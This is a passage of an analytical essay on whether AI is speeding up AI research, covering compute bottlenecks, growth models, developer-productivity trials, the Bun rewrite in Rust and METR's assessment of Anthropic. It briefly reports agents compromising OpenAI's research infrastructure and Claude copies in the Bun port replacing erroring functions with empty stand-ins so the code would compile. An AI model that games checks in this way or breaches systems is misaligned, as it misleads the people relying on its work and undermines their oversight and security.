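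The stock of chips also isn't fixed in practice. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at only 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, so the leading developers can keep growing faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share. After that, their growth depends on how many chips the world makes. An explosion that needs new chips can still happen, but its speed would then depend partly on factories and power stations.

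### Waiting for a training run

Training takes time even when a developer has plenty of chips. Each adjustment to a network's numbers starts from the result of the one before, so engineers can spread the work over more chips only up to a point. Adding researchers doesn't shorten a three-month run.

A developer can shorten its runs by training on less compute, but it then gives up some of the new model's ability. Better algorithms ease that choice. Suppose a run takes 100 days, and efficiency rises fourfold by the time the next one begins. The developer could train a model of the same quality in 25 days. It could also train for 50 days and get the benefit of twice the compute. If it does the latter every time, the runs take

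100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 days

and every model still gets twice the effective compute of the last. The catch is that researchers have to find each fourfold gain in half the time they took to find the one before. By the fifth run, they would have about six days.

Long before then, other delays would matter more than the training. People have to examine the new model, and some of its faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company shut down part of its training system after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened security. A two-week pause would add 14% to a 100-day cycle but more than double a 12-day one.

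Developers don't need a new base model for every improvement, though, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4o, so each round of improvement need not take as long as the longest training runs.

### Tasks that hold back the whole

Compute for experiments is one example of a general problem, in which the part of a job that improves slowly limits the rest. The fullest model of this problem, in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), covers the whole American economy. In the model, output comes from many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so no amount of one task makes up for the lack of another.

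With ten equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5, making nine of the tasks free and unlimited raises output only tenfold, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives. Moving the freed workers to the tenth task raises that limit but doesn't remove it.

In the same model, automation accounts for most past growth. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the gain from automating a task grows every year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks were automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

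They then assume that automation speeds up the search for ideas as well as the production of goods. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth keeps speeding up, and the explosion comes only when machines take over the last tasks people do.

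Several critics think the model is too slow because little in it is specific to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that it has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas companies have good reason to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. It also has no separate loop in which better AI improves AI, and no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human ones. Coey admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner.

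Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give a more developed reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They accept that bottlenecks weaken the feedback, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". At a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, the first 1 per cent increase in AI workers raises output by about half a per cent. Once the number of AI workers has grown a hundredfold, another 1 per cent adds only about a hundredth of a per cent. But Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. If the share of tasks left to people halved every year, the ceiling on output would double every year.

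The most striking results in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* leave out bottlenecks. The paper finds that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that fully automating software research, with a little automation elsewhere, could bring it about within six years. Both results assume a σ of 1 between tasks. With bottlenecks, the threshold would be higher, by an amount that depends on how fast AI can learn the remaining tasks.

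For AI research, the reply also covers only half of the difficulty, the tasks that people do, such as choosing which results to pursue. Computers already run the experiments, and they are limited by the supply of chips. An AI that took over the last human task in a laboratory would still have to wait for its tests. Davidson and colleagues' model also covers this problem, since it includes hardware research. They find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. But factories still have to make the chips that AI designs.

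### How developers split their compute

The dispute would be easier to settle if developers published how much of their compute goes to experiments, to final training runs and to AI researchers. They began to publish some of this information in 2026. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing put its compute bill at $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

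Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track three things, including the allocation of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the first figures, for the week of 13 to 20 July. Research and development driven by AI used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute, and safety work used about 6 per cent. Neither figure separates experiments from final training runs. The one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu used does, but it comes from a different company and dates from 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* added less than it might have, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

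OpenAI has published more about its use of AI agents than about its experiments. In mid-August the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The number of experiments per active researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. AI labour may have contributed to this, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a great deal over the same period, so the figure doesn't show what the agents would have achieved with a fixed stock of chips. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

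Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the effect of more productive researchers at Anthropic from the effect of more compute. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so σ is 1. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast if compute stays the same, and four times as fast if compute also grows fourfold. Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to buy more compute as its researchers become more productive. Once he allows for that, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent.

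The same formula implies that if AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, a developer would do best to use 55 per cent of them to run AI researchers and 45 per cent for experiments. Anthropic's 12 per cent suggests that developers are still a long way from that point, although the category may also include experiments that AI agents start.

OpenAI's security measures provided a small natural test of whether chips are scarce. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, to more secure systems. Over the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59 per cent, and the number assigned to other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. These may have been less valuable, since a company that has paid for its chips will find some use for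 them.

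## What AI tools have done to programmers' output

AI tools ease a shortage of engineering talent only if programmers get more done with them. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the factor by which the tools multiply a person's or team's output. A programmer with an uplift of 2 produces as much as two equally good programmers without AI.

Researchers can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides which programmers may use AI, or which tasks they may use it on. They can ask programmers how much AI helps them, which is easy but unreliable. Or they can count what programmers produce, usually in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer asks colleagues to check and merge into the shared code. Counts cover real work on a large scale, but they don't measure how valuable the code is, and it is hard to know how much the same people would have written without AI.

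### The first trials

GitHub Copilot, which at first mainly suggested code as the programmer typed, became generally available in June 2022. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises the early experiments. In one, programmers with Copilot finished a single, self-contained task, building a simple web server in JavaScript, 55.8 per cent faster than those without it. Three later experiments covered the ordinary work of 4,867 developers, and those with access to Copilot completed 26 per cent more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that these developers worked at Microsoft, Accenture and another very large company, and that the gains were concentrated among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

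In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). Yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because many of the larger speedup figures published since then also rely on people's own estimates.

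### Why METR had to change its design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks in total. This time the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect, and the original group's runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

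METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

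A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on each. One more task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of more than half. If the developer leaves out the longest task, the trial finds a saving of 10 per cent.

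Task times also became harder to measure, because developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent was running, could not easily say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to work either with AI throughout or without it. None of these solves every problem. Fixed tasks stop people from holding work back, but they may not resemble programmers' normal work. Few AI enthusiasts will volunteer for a trial in which they might have to give up AI altogether.

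*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, an entry in the American Economic Association's register of trials, describes a newer trial that uses fixed tasks, with one-day sessions held in July and August 2026 for employees of an Indian IT services firm. The trial randomly assigned each person to work with no AI, Copilot with only a small Claude model, or Copilot with larger models as well. Participants added features to an application whose code had never been online, and hidden tests graded their work. This design could measure how much a better model adds, which METR's trials could not. But participants had only three and a half hours for seven tasks, an average of half an hour each, so the trial leaves out the long jobs on which programmers report saving the most time.

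### What programmers report

Surveys give higher figures than the trials. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

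Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams. The question covered only projects they would have worked on even without AI, but Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

In another METR project, a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR employees and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) found that the tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as an upper bound because people tend to give AI the jobs it does best, as well as some they would otherwise have skipped.

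### Counting pull requests

The most detailed count comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

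AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that person's earlier output, and with the output of colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive at the level of use they had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare developers who have started using AI only with those who have not yet started, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is statistically conclusive. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

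The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. With AI, developers' output rose by 44 per cent in newer code and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in code begun before 2022. Average spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

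*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or a similar version of Copilot in early January 2026. Over the next four months, they merged 24 per cent more pull requests than expected based on the output of colleagues who used neither tool (confidence interval about 15 to 34 per cent). Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so this is the extra gain from switching to agents. The gain lasted, whereas in an earlier study of a different tool it disappeared within three months.

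Engineers merged 50 per cent more in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they did not use them. Some of that difference may come from workload, since engineers have more reason to use a coding tool when they have more coding to do. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

### What an eightfold rise in code could mean

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

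Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for a researcher's total output. He began with a standard formula from economics:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, uplift is 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked, which gives √8, or about 2.8.

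This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1 between code and other work. Kwa found that changing σ hardly affects the answer.

| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have needed AI to make coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If σ is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel at an eightfold rise because 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4.

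The answer is much more sensitive to β. Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code takes up about a third of a software engineer's work. With a β of one third, uplift is exactly 2.

The new code may also be worth less per line. In METR's first trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and with a β of one third, uplift is only about 1.6. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains so much of the rise. At the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level, although the newer models were not much wordier.

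With AI tools, people also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a similar argument on its blog, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. One reader objected that good companies hold programmers responsible for the quality of whatever they merge.

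Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate is plausible, but it depends on whether researchers used to spend half their time coding and whether most of the new code is useful. If AI also helps with other work, as Anthropic's staff say it does, the true figure could be higher.

### The rewriting of Bun

One project showed a far larger gain than any of these averages. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and the team kept finding crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many of these errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496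 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

He spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. At the busiest times, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for reasons the result was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The first complete draft did not run. The copies fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported, then worked through the failures in Bun's test suite until every test passed.

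Sumner had to intervene often. Early on, the copies kept undoing one another's changes. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He usually changed the instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, or about a hundred times as much human time. But he says the team would never have spent that year, so the realistic alternative was to keep the old version. Compared with the old version, the new one fixes 128 bugs, runs 2 to 5 per cent faster and uses much less memory in some cases. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed. When Claude Code switched to it in June, "barely anyone noticed", which Sumner took as a good sign. In July, eight weeks after he merged the code, the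 new version was still available only as a preview. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used one of Anthropic's unreleased models.

### Why copying a program is easier than inventing one

In a port, programmers move an existing program to another language. The old program already defines almost everything the new one should do, so most of what Brooks called the essential difficulty is gone. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on both versions, and they made more than a million checks.

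The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* concludes that a rewrite like Bun's needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. It also explains that rewrites used to go badly because one group kept adding features to the original program while another rebuilt it, so a nine-month plan could take more than two years. An 11-day port mostly avoids this problem.

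New software has no finished version to compare it with, and programmers can write tests only for requirements they have thought of. Code that passes its tests may still be unacceptable. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests, according to its *Notes*.

Google announced in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not said how many attempts it took to write. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, with many examples online, and Google did not report whether the agents had copied any. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues accepted that agents can now work for very long periods on some kinds of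 task without getting stuck, but they did not think the demonstration revealed much about whether agents can create new kinds of software.

Some AI research resembles porting software, in that an engineer who speeds up a training program can check that the new version gives the same results as the old one. Inventing a new training method is different because there is no correct version to compare it with.

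### How much has reached users

Some sceptics say that companies where AI writes nearly all the code have seen only moderate gains in what their users receive. Several companies now use AI to that extent, or come close. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research. The review also reports that the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week written entirely by AI agents.

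The amount of code is a poor guide to what users get. GitHub stored about a billion sets of changes in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was on course for about 14 billion a year. The world's software was probably not improving 14 times as fast.

*Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers from the software analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. If a company ships more faults along with more features, its users may be little better off.

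The company that He and colleagues studied did better. Its developers produced about twice as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, and the share of changes they later had to undo stayed about the same. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. With less human review, a steady rate of reversals is weaker evidence of quality than it would have been before.

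Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service for developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. This is one success, chosen by the company that sells the model, but it shows that AI can improve a product by doing work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

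The sceptics' claim is plausible for the average company. Researchers have counted code, pull requests and faults, but nobody has directly measured how much the finished products improved. The best estimates are that AI increased pull requests by about 15 to 50 per cent, and the software's users probably gained less than that where the extra changes were minor or faulty. Companies with heavy AI use, newer code and good tests could have gained much more.

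### Which skills became cheap

With AI tools, writing code from a clear description now takes little effort, even for people who are not programmers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks almost as often as software engineers. The tools have also made it easier to translate code between languages, clear compiler errors and repair failed tests, at least where a computer can check the result.

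Subject knowledge is still valuable. In the same sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. For example, a programmer who understands tax law can get a better payroll program out of Claude than one who does not.

There is little evidence that AI has made experienced engineers less valuable. Early Copilot mostly helped juniors, which narrowed the gap with their seniors. But at the company with the doubling target, AI raised output by 27 per cent for ordinary engineers and 42 per cent for senior engineers, a difference that was not statistically significant. If everyone's output rises by about the same percentage, the best engineers keep the same relative lead.

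Reviewers' time has become scarcer. Each reviewer at that company handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck. So far, AI can do only part of this work. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

Developers interviewed and surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found agents suitable for simple, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. But agents are improving quickly. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

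For the argument about talent, these findings suggest that AI now adds more engineering skill than it uses up, at least for people who use it heavily. They also explain why eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. People still have to decide what is worth building and whether to trust the result. Even the Bun port depended on an expert, Sumner, who had written the original and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions.

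## Whether AI research is already speeding up

Programmers at AI companies now produce far more code, but an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the models improve. People who write about AI automating AI research often conflate four claims: that a developer is giving AI more of its research tasks, that the AI is completing more of those tasks without help, that the developer's models are improving faster than they used to, and that the pace will keep rising because each better model speeds up work on the next.

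AI could take over half of a company's tasks without speeding up its progress, if those tasks had never been holding it back. The pace of progress could also double once and then stay constant. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published figures on tasks handed over to AI, tasks completed and the pace of progress, but nobody has directly measured whether that pace is still rising.

### Tasks handed over and tasks completed

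In August 2026 AI was doing 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, according to a company figure that GovAI quotes. The share had been 1 per cent five months earlier, and that rise is more striking than the level. If the work AI does no longer takes up people's time, and they do the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law gives 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times the output. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely. It could be smaller if AI is doing jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

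OpenAI's spending figures also show how much work people hand over to agents. In its November report, OpenAI put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day, up from about $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday also measures work handed over. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this figure is based on running time, so an agent that works for eight hours and finds nothing still adds a full day.

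EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's estimates, from the same November report, of how often its agents completed tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

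Agents' success rates differ greatly by type of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

When an agent's success rate rises, the time it saves can rise disproportionately. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and she does the task herself whenever the agent fails. At a 23 per cent success rate, she spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, saving only 0.2 hours. At 46 per cent she spends 2.1 hours, saving more than four times as much, and at 79 per cent she spends 1.1 hours.

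The rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. They understate the agents' improvement if researchers assign harder work as the agents get better, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail.

In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it warned that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for agent use, code and experiments, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

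### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use from 12 August to 29 October. They also interviewed employees in about 15 sessions.

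METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself. But as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR saw their scores and knew when each model had become available to most of the company's staff. Those dates matter because a model can start helping with research well before its public release, and Anthropic never releases some models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

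Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to progress at Anthropic.

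Benchmarks are also becoming less informative, because the latest models score nearly perfectly on many of Anthropic's tests. METR has the same difficulty with publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

Anthropic had reached a similar figure. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

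These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because METR and Anthropic both worked from Anthropic's records. No outside group has done a comparable study of another developer.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate, and would on its own make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

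METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes from its interviews mentioned hiring as a factor, and one of them considered it the biggest. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted except for the words "non-AI factor".

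Even with training compute ruled out as the cause of the acceleration, compute for experiments could still explain some of it. Tadepalli, who allows for extra chips, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. That share is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because his result depends on a formula with assumed weights and METR's depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

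METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. If METR is right about both the 80 per cent and this limit, most of the speed-up so far has come from people working with AI.

More worryingly, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers cannot check this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful evidence on whether a shortage of experiments limits AI researchers.

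Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. The company said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. The missing evidence might not settle the matter anyway. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

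Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make the assessment easier to trust, but they do not make up for the evidence Anthropic removed.

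### A jump, a steeper line or a rising curve

METR's figure of 1.9 measures how much faster progress has become, but not whether it is still accelerating. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table shows three simple ways a score could gain 29 points in the year to October 2026, and what would happen if each continued for another year.

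| What happened after October 2025 | Pace in October 2026 | Total gain by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, with the old pace before and after | 15 points a year | 44 points |
| A switch to a faster, steady pace | 29 points a year | 58 points |
| A pace that rises by the same proportion every month | 50 points a year | 125 points |

Of the three paths, only the one with a rising pace resembles an intelligence explosion, but all three reach the same score after one year. The models released during that year can help distinguish the paths, but there are few of these models and each score has a wide margin of error.

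Some sceptics attribute the apparent acceleration to a single jump in scores. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models that ranks above Opus, its earlier top family. If Mythos raised the scores only once, the pace of progress could be the same before and after. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit this reading, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models do not. Those internal scores also helped raise the estimate of the acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

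When dprkay had an AI refit METR's graph, a mixture of the two explanations fitted quite well. In that version, scores jump with Mythos and then rise about 1.6 times as fast as before, or 1.7 times if Mythos took ten weeks to affect research. But dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace, which would mean it is still accelerating. The error bars are wide enough that the change of slope could also be noise.

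AI progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it examined. That acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a time even if people do all the research.

A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. A graph that combines several families of models could mislead similarly.

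The single jump is therefore less convincing than when only public scores were available. A lasting doubling fits the evidence better and is compatible with Naam's view that the feedback is still far too weak to sustain itself.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra draws a much more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

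Cotra starts from the two sources of progress, better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute two doublings a year, for a total of four. To reach eight while compute still contributes two, algorithms must contribute six, three times as many as before. If compute contributed less than half of the earlier progress, the required increase is smaller, and Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it comes from AI.

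Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra compute takes nine times the labour (3²), and doubling it takes four times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find, since faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, and arrives at an uplift of perhaps tenfold. She pictures each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

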